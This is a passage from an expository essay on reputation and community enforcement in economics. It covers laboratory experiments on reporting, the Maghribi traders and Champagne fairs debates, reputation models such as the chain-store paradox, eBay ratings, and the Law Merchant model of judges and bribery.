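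The published version, Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2025), also allows players to add false entries. A player who can add entries but not erase them can give himself today any record he might have later, so his prospects can only get worse over time. If entries are sometimes wrong, long-lived players again almost never cooperate. If entries are always accurate, full cooperation is possible, because a defection leaves a bad entry that false praise cannot remove. A platform that can stop only one kind of manipulation should therefore make its bad entries accurate and permanent.

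Pei cites a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who found that only 0.07% of reviews on eBay were negative, although their survey suggested that many more buyers were dissatisfied. Bribery and harassment by sellers account for part of the gap, but unhappy customers also have little reason to write a review.

### Strangers in the laboratory

John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested contagion in 2009, using payoffs proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 90% chance of another round. Subjects learned to cooperate with experience when they had a fixed partner, but not when partners changed at random, although theory allows cooperation there too. Giving subjects some information about their changing partners did not help. In the same year Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found some cooperation in anonymous groups of four, with a 95% chance of another round. Their subjects cooperated more when they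 could see the histories of identifiable partners. The smaller groups may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since defection spreads back to the defector sooner in a group of four.

In these experiments, the researchers supplied any information about past play. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Kamei and Nesterov, 2024), subjects chose whether to supply it. The study put 360 students into groups of eight, with random partners and a 5% chance that play would end after each round. Two cooperators earned 25 points each, and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player defected, he earned 30 and the cooperator earned 5. After each round, a subject could report what his partner had done. Reports were always true. Depending on the group, a report was free or cost 1 point, and it went either to the partner's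 next opponent alone or to all his later ones. The table shows how often subjects reported.

| Who sees the report | Free | Costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| **The next partner only** | 71.7% | 20.7% |
| **All later partners** | 77.5% | 28.4% |

Without any reports, subjects cooperated 35.2% of the time. Free reports raised this to 49.7% when only the next partner saw them and 58.2% when everyone did. Reports that cost 1 point (less than a penny) and reached only one person had little effect. Costly reports to all later partners raised cooperation, but only after subjects had spent several games learning to use them.

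Reporting a cheat helps his future partners more than the person who reports him, so the steep fall in reporting looks like second-order free riding. But when reports were costly and permanent, cooperators still paid to report a defector they had met 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a fellow cooperator. Defectors rarely paid to report anyone. Anger at cheats may therefore motivate some of the reporting that selfish players would leave to others.

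*Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation* (Nesterov, 2023) describes another experiment, in which subjects paid to give their partners ratings, which didn't have to be accurate, or both ratings and written reviews. Both options raised cooperation, but ratings with reviews raised it significantly more than ratings alone. This may be because a review, unlike a number, can explain why somebody defected, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

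Good records don't always change behaviour. Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, found that information about partners' past play may not improve cooperation by itself, and estimated that some of their subjects always defected. In Kamei and Nesterov's experiment, subjects defected about 42% of the time even with free permanent reports, although the δ of 0.95 was far above the threshold for cooperation of 1/4 that the payoffs imply for a fixed pair.

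### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders are the best-known and most disputed historical example of a community that enforced honesty by reputation. These Jewish merchants from North Africa sent goods around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents abroad to sell them. An agent could steal the proceeds or lie about the price. Many of the merchants' letters survived in the Geniza, the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. The economic historian Avner Greif used them in a series of works from 1989 onwards to argue that the traders formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents, hired only each other, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated one of them.

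By Greif's account, other traders accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement around 1055, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had compensated his victim.

In Greif's model, each merchant has a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent stays honest only if he would lose more by cheating than he could steal. An agent with a clean record risks losing future work with every member, but a known cheat has already lost that work, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. The merchant saves money by hiring someone else, which means he loses nothing by punishing the cheat. This avoids second-order free riding without anyone having to punish merchants who don't join the boycott, but it works only as long as merchants expect each other to shun the cheat.

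In 2012 Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the letters do not show a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively. In their view, the Maghribis also did business with outsiders and used courts and other formal legal means much as merchants elsewhere did. If they are right, the traders are a poor example of reputation replacing public institutions.

Greif replied in the same journal that the critics had misread documents and relied on lawsuits unrelated to long-distance trade. He used counts of the surviving documents and individual cases to argue that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their agents.

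The small number of recorded boycotts doesn't show whether reputation mattered, because merchants seldom have to carry out a threat that works. A lawsuit doesn't prove that reputation was unimportant either, since merchants in Sicily could learn from a verdict in Cairo whom to avoid. Better evidence would be how often merchants who fell out with an agent went to court, and whether others kept hiring him afterwards. Greif's counts provide evidence on the use of courts, but the evidence on later hiring comes from a few letters that the two sides interpret differently.

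## Reputation as a belief about what someone is like

In Greif's model of the Maghribi traders, every agent would steal if it paid, so a merchant who hears of a theft learns nothing about the thief's character. Most people, though, would conclude that the thief is dishonest and likely to steal again. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines reputation as this kind of belief, one that other players hold about someone's unknown characteristics and use to predict what he will do.

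In the simplest case there are two kinds of player. An honest player always keeps his word, and an *opportunist* cheats whenever he gains by it. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign to his being honest. Their uncertainty is reasonable, since both kinds of people appeared in the dice experiments.

### One seller and two buyers

Suppose a seller meets a new buyer in each of two rounds, and the second buyer sees what happened to the first. A buyer who trusts the seller gains 1 if the seller honours the trust and loses 1 if he abuses it. If a buyer stays away, both get 0. The seller gets 1 for honouring trust and 2 for abusing it, and he values both rounds equally. Buyers initially believe there is a 1/3 chance that he is honest.

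In a single round, an opportunist would abuse any trust, so a buyer who trusted would get 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, and no buyer would trust. With two rounds, the first buyer trusts, for the following reasons.

1. An opportunist abuses trust in the last round, so the second buyer trusts only if his belief that the seller is honest is at least 1/2.
2. An opportunist who abuses the first buyer gives himself away. The second buyer stays away, and the seller earns 2 in total.
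3. Buyers can't expect opportunists always to abuse the first buyer. If they did, honouring would prove honesty, the second buyer would trust, and an opportunist could earn 1 + 2 = 3 by honouring.
4. Buyers can't expect opportunists always to honour either. Honouring would then prove nothing, the belief would stay at 1/3, the second buyer would stay away, and an opportunist would earn only 1. So he must choose at random.
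5. He is willing to do so only if both choices earn him 2. If the second buyer trusts with probability t after seeing the first treated well, honouring earns 1 + 2t, so t is 1/2.
6. The second buyer is willing to choose at random only if his belief is exactly 1/2. Honest sellers, a third of the total, must therefore make up half of those who honour. The other half must be opportunists, so half of the opportunists honour.
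7. The first buyer thus expects good treatment with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. He gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average by trusting.

The buyers' doubt helps the opportunist and hurts the honest seller. The opportunist earns 2, but would earn nothing if buyers knew he was an opportunist. The honest seller earns 1 in the first round and 1/2 on average in the second, but would earn 2 if buyers could recognise him.

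When a buyer sees trust honoured, the new belief in honesty is the old belief divided by the probability of good treatment that buyers had expected. In the example, the belief rises from 1/3 to (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2. A buyer trusts when the expected probability of good treatment is above 1/2, so he needs only half the belief in honesty that the next buyer will need.

| Rounds left, including this one | A buyer trusts if the belief is above | An opportunist is sure to honour if the belief is above |
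|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | never |
| **2** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **3** | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **11** | 1/2,048 | 1/1,024 |

If the seller in the example had ten rounds ahead of him, he would honour trust in the first eight whatever kind of seller he was, so the buyers would learn nothing about him from those rounds. An opportunist would start to cheat only in the last two. He would earn 8 + 2 = 10 points.

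### The chain-store paradox

Economists first worked out this reasoning for a firm that wanted a reputation for aggression. A chain store has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain gets 2 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the chain gets 0 by sharing the market and −1 by fighting a price war. The rival gets 0 by staying out, 1/2 if the chain shares and −1/2 if the chain fights.

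In a single town the chain would share, since 0 is better than −1, so the rival enters. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that even with twenty towns, the chain can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, though common sense suggests that strategy. The chain has nobody left to frighten in the last town, so it shares there. Fighting in the town before would therefore deter nobody, so it shares there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Cooperation breaks down in the same way when players know which round is last.

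Selten himself found the conclusion hard to believe and called it the chain-store paradox. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose there are a thousand towns, and the chain has fought all of the first hundred rivals. Selten's argument implies that the next rival should still expect the chain to share the market, although that prediction has just failed a hundred times.

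Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains by fighting. A weak chain can then fight in order to look strong. With the payoffs above, even if that chance is one in a thousand, a weak chain would certainly fight while more than ten towns remain, so rivals stay out and it never has to. The arithmetic matches the seller's, with fighting in place of honouring. If rivals give a 1/3 chance that the chain is strong and two towns remain, a weak chain would fight an entrant with probability 1/2. After a fight, the last rival would raise its estimate that the chain is strong to 1/2 and stay out with probability 1/2.

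Even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, the chain still has a reason to fight as long as none of them is sure that the others know it. Selten's argument requires *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows the chain is weak, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Milgrom and Roberts got the same result from a different doubt, in which rivals suspect that the chain may simply follow a rule, such as always fighting. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of a price war, but the chance that the threat keeps rivals out does not.

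### A known last round in the prisoner's dilemma

Two players who know which round is the last defect throughout if both are certain that the other is selfish. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, changed one assumption. Column believes that there is a small probability q that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is an opportunist, who has every strategy available. The argument that the opportunist will imitate tit-for-tat takes four steps:

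1. If Row makes a move that tit-for-tat would not, he reveals that he is an opportunist. The game then unravels, and both get 1 in every remaining round. Row gains at most 2 points by giving himself away, since he gets at most 3 in that round instead of 1.
2. As long as Row has not given himself away, Column can cooperate until Row defects. If Row is the tit-for-tat kind, this earns Column 1 point a round more than mutual defection. With n rounds left, Column can therefore expect at least qn − 1 points more than mutual defection would bring.
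3. Someone who plays tit-for-tat never ends up more than 3 points behind his partner. An opportunist who imitates it therefore does nearly as well as Column.
4. If enough rounds remain, this is worth more than the 2 points in the first step, so the opportunist keeps imitating tit-for-tat.

For the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, their formula shows that the opportunist is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain, which is 82 rounds if q is 1/10. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the game. In a game of a thousand rounds, both players therefore cooperate in at least the first 917, except in equilibria where another equilibrium would be better for both. The true number of cooperative rounds is probably higher, since Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose.

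This may explain why people in experiments cooperate for a while and then stop. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

The result depends on the kind of person Column suspects he is facing. Suppose instead that Column thinks Row may enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator, while everyone knows that Column himself is selfish. Then both defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain, because each must also expect the other to cooperate. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by choosing the right doubt, and that nothing in game theory would help him choose it. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved much of this by showing that, in a long enough game,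 a small chance that players are committed to a suitable strategy can support any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in an equilibrium of the single game.

### What a patient player can count on

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, got around this problem. They asked how badly a patient player could do in any equilibrium against a series of opponents who each play once, rather than trying to work out exactly what the players would do.

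Suppose a firm does careful or careless work, and each new customer chooses between its expensive service and its cheap one. The firm and the customer choose at the same time, and later customers see how the firm worked. The firm's payoffs, listed first in each cell, are the same as Row's in the running example.

| | Customer buys expensive | Customer buys cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
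| **Firm is careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always earns 1 point more from careless work than from careful work. A customer prefers the expensive service if the chance of careful work is above 1/2. The firm would therefore most like to commit publicly to careful work, which would earn it 2 points a round. Economists call these 2 points the firm's *Stackelberg* payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move first.

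Now suppose customers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is the kind that is always careful. A selfish firm can choose to be careful in every round. A customer buys the cheap service only if they expect careful work with probability 1/2 or less, so when the work turns out careful, the probability that the firm is always careful at least doubles in customers' eyes. It can double only nine times, from 1/1,000 to 512/1,000, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. This means at most nine customers buy the cheap service, and the firm gets 2 from each of the others.

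If those nine come first, the firm's average payoff is 2δ⁹, which is 1.83 when δ is 0.99. Since the firm could have earned this much by always being careful, it must earn at least as much in every equilibrium. When customers have no doubts about what kind of firm they face, a patient firm might get 2 a round or only 1, but a slight doubt rules out the equilibria with low payoffs. This holds even if customers suspect other kinds of firm as well, provided that they give some probability to the careful kind.

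The argument requires that customers see careful work even when they bought the cheap service. That fails in the earlier example, because a buyer who stays away sees nothing. The next buyer has no more reason to trust the seller, who may never get the chance to prove himself. Levine and Fudenberg note that they must modify the result for games like this. A new seller can sometimes attract buyers with a discount. In the single-round example, a price cut worth a little over 1/3 would persuade a buyer to take the risk.

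The effect of reputation is harder to predict when customers may leave for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) concludes that when a game may end permanently, economists can make no general prediction about the patient player's payoff without strong assumptions about how the game ends. The opponents' patience also matters, because an opponent who will be there for years may suspect that the firm will behave well only until he commits himself, and good behaviour beforehand cannot disprove this.

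The wish for a good reputation can also make an honest person behave worse. Suppose an honest mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine or just a tune-up, while dishonest mechanics always sell the engine. If he replaces an engine that really has failed, customers may take him for a cheat, so he recommends a tune-up instead. Motorists who foresee this don't come to him at all. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, trace such cases to two features: customers are free to stay away, and anything that would make them want to come may also look like something a bad type would do. The harm can disappear if customers think it likely enough that they are dealing with someone honest.

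### Why reputations fade

Customers rarely see how carefully a firm worked, only its results, which can be bad by accident. Suppose careful work turns out well 90% of the time and careless work 50% of the time. If customers are certain what kind of firm it is, accidents limit what it can earn. Customers must sometimes punish bad results to keep the firm careful, and some of those results come from careful work. A formula in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's working paper *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003) gives 1.75 as the most a patient firm can average in any equilibrium. A small chance that the firm is the committed kind raises this to nearly 2 or more.

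But the advantage is temporary. The published version, *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), proves that a firm can't forever keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium if the game were played only once. Careful work is not an equilibrium of that game, because the firm gets 1 more point by being careless. With probability 1, customers eventually learn that a selfish firm is selfish.

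A selfish firm with an excellent reputation loses little by one careless job. Suppose customers are 99.9% sure that it is the committed kind, and expect a selfish firm to be careless. A bad result is five times as likely after careless work, so one bad result lowers their confidence only to about 99.5%. They keep buying the expensive service, and the firm has gained a point. It will therefore be careless now and then, and over the years the extra bad results will reveal that it is selfish. The firm can't avoid this by convincing customers that even a selfish firm would always be careful. They would then learn nothing about its kind from the results, and if they respond only to what they believe about its kind, it would have no reason to take care.

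This result depends on accidents. If customers could see the work itself, one careless job would expose the firm at once, and fear of exposure could keep it careful forever.

The firm can earn a high average payoff and still eventually lose its reputation because the average depends mostly on early rounds. With δ at 0.99, everything after the 500th round makes up less than 1% of the total, so what happens then hardly matters to the firm, though it does matter to the customers of that time.

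Many old firms still have good reputations, so something must renew customers' doubt about them. Wolitzky describes two possibilities. A firm may change its kind from time to time, for example when it gets a new manager, so customers can never be sure what kind it is. Or customers may see only recent conduct. In Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz's model of this second case, a selfish firm with a clean recent record exploits its customers, then slowly regains their trust and exploits them again.

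### Ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces give strangers a way to form these beliefs. On eBay, the auction site, buyers and sellers can rate each other after a sale. For years a seller's score was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively. A good score deters cheating only if buyers pay more to sellers who have one, since otherwise a seller would lose nothing by ruining it.

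*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reviews fifteen earlier studies, most of which found that better ratings brought higher prices or more sales. But a seller with good ratings may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster, which researchers can seldom observe. Resnick and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with their co-author John Swanson, an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his own highly rated identity and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots from the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price.

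Whether the 8.1% premium is enough to keep a dealer honest depends on how much he has left to sell. If he takes a payment and sends nothing, he gains at most the price of the lot. If he then loses the whole premium on every later sale, thirteen sales of the same size would cost him more than he gained. A dealer about to retire would lose little by cheating.

A cheat may also keep most of the premium. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without negative ratings, and found that one or two negatives made no difference to what buyers would pay. The result surprised them, but it has at least two plausible explanations. A seller with a bad score can register again under another name, so buyers may already be as wary of newcomers as they are of sellers with a few complaints. Buyers may also have missed the complaints, because the auction page showed only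 the net score and they had to scroll through the comments to find the negative ones. A study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu supports the second explanation. It found that negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying the share of ratings that were negative in 2003.

Because buyers on eBay rarely complain, they learn little from a good rating. Suppose honest sellers get a good rating 99% of the time and opportunists 90%. A buyer who initially thinks there is a 1/3 chance that a seller is honest raises that to about 35% after one good rating and lowers it to about 5% after one bad one. Rare complaints should matter far more than praise, which makes it more striking that buyers in the experiment were indifferent to them.

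Ratings can also lose their meaning over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where average ratings rose over the years. They attribute much of the rise to employers who did not want to harm the workers they rated. As high scores become normal, a middling score hurts a worker more, so employers feel more pressure to give a high one.

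Other sellers buy positive reviews. In a study published in 2022, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The purchased reviews raised ratings for a short time and increased sales. A new seller of good products might buy reviews just to get started, since people who don't buy the products can't discover how good they are. But after the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. The researchers concluded that most of the sellers who bought reviews had poor products.

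## A judge who keeps the records

A seller who pays for reviews can mislead the next customer because nobody checks whether the reviews are true. Medieval merchants had the same problem with accusations. If Ana told a fair full of strangers that Bruno had cheated her, they could not tell whether he had or whether she was trying to get out of a debt. Milgrom and colleagues had proved that traders cheat at every opportunity when they have no information about each other. They asked how much a judge could help if he settled disputes and kept a record of his verdicts but could not seize anyone's goods, so that a merchant who lost a case could walk away without paying. They called this judge the Law Merchant, after the commercial law of medieval Europe.

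### Six stages

As in that proof, traders never meet the same partner twice and know only what has happened to themselves. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 simplifies the arithmetic and changes nobody's choices. A trader then gets 2 for cheating an honest partner, 1 if both are honest, 0 if both cheat, and −1 if only his partner cheats. Two traders who refuse to deal with each other also get 0. Each round has six stages:

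1. Each trader may ask the judge about his partner, at a cost Q. The judge reports whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who has asked and what the judge answered.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A trader who made a query at the start may accuse his partner before the judge, at a cost C.
4. The judge discovers the truth. If the accuser was honest and his partner cheated, the judge awards the accuser a sum J.
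5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J, because a merchant who has to sell land or ship money abroad to settle a debt loses some of its value on the way.
6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment permanently in the cheat's record.

Milgrom and colleagues then describe how traders should behave. Traders with clean records query the judge, and two of them are honest with each other if both have queried. Otherwise the traders refuse to deal, which in the model means that both cheat. Victims appeal to the judge, and a cheat pays the judgment against him unless he already has an unpaid one.

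### Why traders do their part

At each stage, someone is tempted to save money by not doing his part. The payment is the easiest place to begin, because the earlier stages depend on it.

A cheat who pays the judge's award keeps a clean record. In every later round he earns 1 from honest trade, less Q for the query, and this future trade is worth (1 − Q)δ ÷ (1 − δ) to him now. A cheat who refuses saves f(J) but gets 0 in every later round, since nobody will deal with him. He therefore pays if f(J) is no more than the value of his future trade. Up to that limit, the award works without a bailiff because a merchant who refuses to pay loses his future trade, whereas the fine failed at any size because defectors lost nothing by refusing to pay it.

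This assumes that other merchants will really shun Bruno. Carla lost a point when she turned away an honest deal from him, so she preferred to leave his punishment to others. But once Bruno has an unpaid judgment on his record, he has no future trade to lose, so he would cheat her and refuse to pay any new judgment too. Carla therefore refuses him to protect herself, and the boycott works even if merchants have no public spirit.

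The victim also has to come forward. He has already lost his money, and an appeal costs him C more. He appeals only if the award is at least C and he expects the cheat to pay it. If victims didn't appeal, the judge would never hear of the cheating and the records would stay empty.

The query is the hardest stage to explain. When everybody is honest, a query never turns up a cheat, and only a trader's current partner would know that he had skipped it. Yet the boycott works only if traders check the records. The solution is to allow appeals only from traders who have made a query. A partner who sees that a trader has not made one can cheat him safely, so traders query to protect themselves and learn about their partners' records in the process. The query fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

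Write α for the payoff from cheating an honest partner. Traders stay honest if a judgment costs at least what they gain by cheating, which is α − 1. Together these requirements give the condition for honest trade:

(1 − Q)δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The term on the right is the larger of the two amounts in brackets. In words, paying the judgment must cost the cheat no more than he would lose in future trade by refusing. It must also cost him at least as much as he gained by cheating, and the judgment must be large enough to cover the victim's cost of appealing.

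### The condition in numbers

Milgrom and colleagues list some combinations of costs that satisfy the condition. The first has the same payoffs as the running dilemma, with α = 2. A query costs 0.5, an appeal costs 0.5, and half of any transfer is lost. Cheating gains a trader 1, so the judgment must cost him at least 1. The victim must receive at least 0.5 to cover his appeal, which also requires the cheat to pay at least 1. A judgment that costs the cheat 1 and brings the victim 0.5 meets both requirements.

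The cheat will pay it if 0.5δ ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 1, which is true when δ is at least 2/3. The table shows a trader's payoffs after subtracting the cost of his query, with totals for one δ below this threshold and one above it.

| What the trader does | This round | Each later round | Total, δ = 0.6 | Total, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is honest** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| **Cheats and pays** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
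| **Cheats and refuses** | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If queries were free, the threshold would be 1/2, as it is for traders who already know each other's records. Paying for the information makes future trade less profitable, so traders must care more about the future. Expensive appeals also raise the threshold. If an appeal cost 1, the victim would need to receive 1, so the cheat would have to pay 2, although a judgment of 1 is enough to deter him. The threshold would then be 0.8. The most demanding example on the list has a payoff of 7 for cheating and an appeal that costs 3, and it still works with a δ of 0.9 if queries cost a third of the profit from honest trade.

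The judge can also be too severe. With a δ of 0.8 and the original costs, future trade is worth 2. If a judgment cost the cheat 3, he would refuse to pay. The victim would foresee this and not appeal, so cheating would go unpunished. In Becker's theory, where offenders cannot refuse to pay, a heavier fine always deters more.

Since nobody cheats in this equilibrium, the only cost is the query, but in the example it still takes half of honest traders' profit. Milgrom and colleagues argue that any system of boycotts must spend something on information and that a central record is a cheap way to supply it. Without a judge, each merchant would have to question his partner's earlier partners. The judge has already settled who was in the wrong, so he only has to report whether a judgment remains unpaid. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the cost data to prove that no other institution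 would be cheaper.

The condition makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. If nobody else queried the judge, a trader who did would pay 0.5 and his partner would still cheat him. Universal cheating is therefore also an equilibrium, so for honest trade, merchants must somehow come to expect that others will use the judge. The model also assumes that the judge reports truthfully and never mistakes an honest trader for a cheat.

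### A judge who extorts

Milgrom and colleagues drop the last assumption in an extension of the model. Before the traders make their queries, the judge may demand a bribe B from a trader with a clean record, threatening to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. They assume the judge will carry out the threat. Otherwise, the trader could refuse to pay, expecting the judge to back down.

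The trader cannot tell the whole market about the threat, so he protects himself by refusing to pay and staying away from the judge for that round. He refuses because of what he expects to happen if he gives in. In the equilibrium, a trader who has paid once will pay again, up to α − Q, the most he could earn in a round by cheating an honest partner. The judge knows this and will demand the full amount every time. The trader loses nothing by paying again, since he would earn 0 without a clean report, and the judge has no reason to ask for less.

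After paying a bribe, then, the trader has no profits to look forward to. He might as well cheat his current partner and refuse to pay the judgment. This brings him α − Q − B now and nothing later. If he refuses the bribe instead, he gets nothing in this round and then returns to honest trade, so he refuses if

α − Q − B ≤ (1 − Q)δ ÷ (1 − δ).

The judge might ask for a very small bribe, so the condition must hold even when B is close to 0. Moving Q to the other side gives

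α ≤ Q + (1 − Q)δ ÷ (1 − δ).

With the same numbers as before, 2 must be no more than 0.5 + 0.5δ ÷ (1 − δ), which requires a δ of at least 3/4. Honesty among the traders required only 2/3. The requirement is higher here because a trader who refuses to pay a bribe misses a round of trade worth 0.5, while one who pays a judgment does not. If δ is 0.7, future trade is worth about 1.17, which is enough to make a cheat pay a judgment of 1. But a trader who paid the judge 0.3 and cheated his partner would come away with 1.2, which is more than 1.17, so he would pay the bribe.

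When the condition holds, the judge gains nothing by making threats. A trader he threatens refuses and makes no query, so the judge loses his fee. The traders meet each other only once, but each deals with the judge repeatedly, so the judge is like a player with a fixed partner.

The result shows that an honest judge is possible, but it doesn't rule out one who takes moderate bribes. Suppose δ is 0.9 and traders expect him to demand 0.2 in every round, and believe that ruin will follow only if he demands more. They would pay the 0.2 as if it were a higher fee and keep 0.3 a round. Their future trade would be worth 2.7, so they would still have reason to be honest with each other.

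Milgrom and colleagues don't solve another kind of bribery, which they consider the most difficult. A merchant with an unpaid judgment might pay the judge to hide it. With a clean report he could cheat his next partner, refuse to pay again and earn 1.5 in the example, and he could offer the judge part of that. The threat of further demands doesn't deter him, because he has no honest trade left to lose. His victim can't easily expose the judge either, since a merchant with a hidden judgment looks the same as one who cheats and refuses to pay for the first time.

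Guha argues in *Collusion at Champagne* that this weakness prevents the model from explaining how the fairs of medieval Champagne survived for so long. Guha's alternative model adds a competing fair and a guild that can organise merchants to punish a judge caught taking bribes. A corrupt judge then loses many customers at once, and each departure makes his fair less useful to the merchants who remain. The alternative model also covers clients who threaten to smear an honest judge unless he pays them.

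### The fairs of Champagne

Champagne, now part of France, held six trade fairs a year in four towns. Each lasted about six weeks, and from about 1180 to 1300 they were the centre of European trade. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth there to Italians, who brought spices and luxuries. Many merchants sold from samples and promised to deliver the rest later, which gave them a chance to cheat after they had left.

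Milgrom and colleagues offered the fairs as an example of their model, though they acknowledged that merchants there did not have to make a query before each deal. Instead, officials kept out any merchant who had not paid a judgment, so anyone a trader met there presumably had a clean record. They thought that judges had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs. They presented the model as a simplification and considered it a weakness that they had not explained how news of a cheat travelled between trading centres.

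Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) dispute the historical claim. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, they re-examined the evidence and concluded that "there were no private judges". The wardens who ran the fair courts were officials of the count of Champagne and, after 1285, of the French king. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their decisions to higher courts. In 1296, for example, Milan took a dispute with the wardens to the Parlement in Paris, the highest royal court.

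Foreign merchants also had a choice of courts. A charter of 1252 for the town of Provins let them take their cases to the mayor instead of the count's officials. A priory there had its own court for the first week of the autumn fair. It judged quickly, charged low fees, and often sat until midnight on the last day to finish its cases. Edwards and Ogilvie think that this competition encouraged the courts to be fair. They do not deny that merchants cared about each other's reputations, but they find no sign that reputation replaced public courts.

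Some of this evidence is a bigger problem for the 1990 article's title, which refers to "private judges", than for its model. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that the judge might be a local official appointed by the local lord, who could also tax the trade. A judge paid by the count can keep records as well as a private one. The model does need a judge who could not force a merchant to pay once the merchant had gone home, and the evidence on this point is mixed.

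After about 1260, a creditor could ask the wardens of the fairs to write to the authorities wherever his debtor had gone. If three or more letters failed, the wardens could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a merchant from Florence who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor replied that there was no debt, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London. The procedure was slow and often failed. The authorities in Florence once replied that they were too busy, and those in London put the wardens off for seven years.

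Edwards and Ogilvie found no case from before 1260 in which the wardens used such a ban to enforce a merchant's contract, though the fairs had flourished for eighty years by then. They suggest that merchants paid their debts because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away for good, and would then lose the best trading opportunities in Europe. This is very close to the left-hand side of the model's condition, in which a merchant pays as long as the debt is smaller than the value of his future trade. But the courts would have arrested a defaulter who came back, so other merchants did not need to know his record or refuse to deal with him, as the rest of the mechanism requires.

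Greif, who studied the Maghribi traders, had explained the fairs differently. If a town's court failed to make one of its merchants pay a foreigner, the foreigner's town would seize goods from any of that merchant's fellow townsmen, so each town had a reason to judge its own people fairly. Edwards and Ogilvie object that most groups of merchants, including the Flemish, had no courts of their own at the fairs, and that the wardens imposed reprisals as public officials. The case of the Florentine in London fits their view, since the wardens threatened the city whose court had failed to act, not the debtor's own community.

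Sgard (2015), in *Global economic governance during the middle ages*, also doubts that Greif's model applies, because Champagne had no substantial merchant community of its own. In Sgard's account, the fairs came close to having jurisdiction across Europe. Merchants expected distant towns to enforce the fairs' judgments, sometimes through agreements and sometimes through struggles for power. The threat of reprisals depended on the French king's influence abroad and on how much merchants wanted access to the fairs, and it weakened when they had less to gain from coming. Sgard also treats insolvency, rather than dishonesty, as the typical reason for an unpaid debt. The model omits insolvency because it assumes that every cheat can pay. A boycott would prevent a bankrupt merchant from earning the money he owed.

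The end of the fairs provides some evidence about extortion by rulers. Sgard notes that merchants had to bargain with the rulers of the fairs for guarantees against it. Those guarantees failed after Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. In 1291 the king arrested Italian merchants in France and released them in return for large payments. He and his officials collected further payments from them in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. In 1297 royal officials also arrested the Flemish merchants at one fair and sold their goods. Taxes from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 about two years later. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the decline mainly on royal policy, including the war with Flanders and a ban on exporting wool.

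These merchants faced the repeated demands that the model's traders fear would follow a first bribe, but unlike those traders, they paid the first time. Many had goods and debts in France that they could not take with them, so they stood to lose more than a missed round by refusing.

### What remains if the history is wrong

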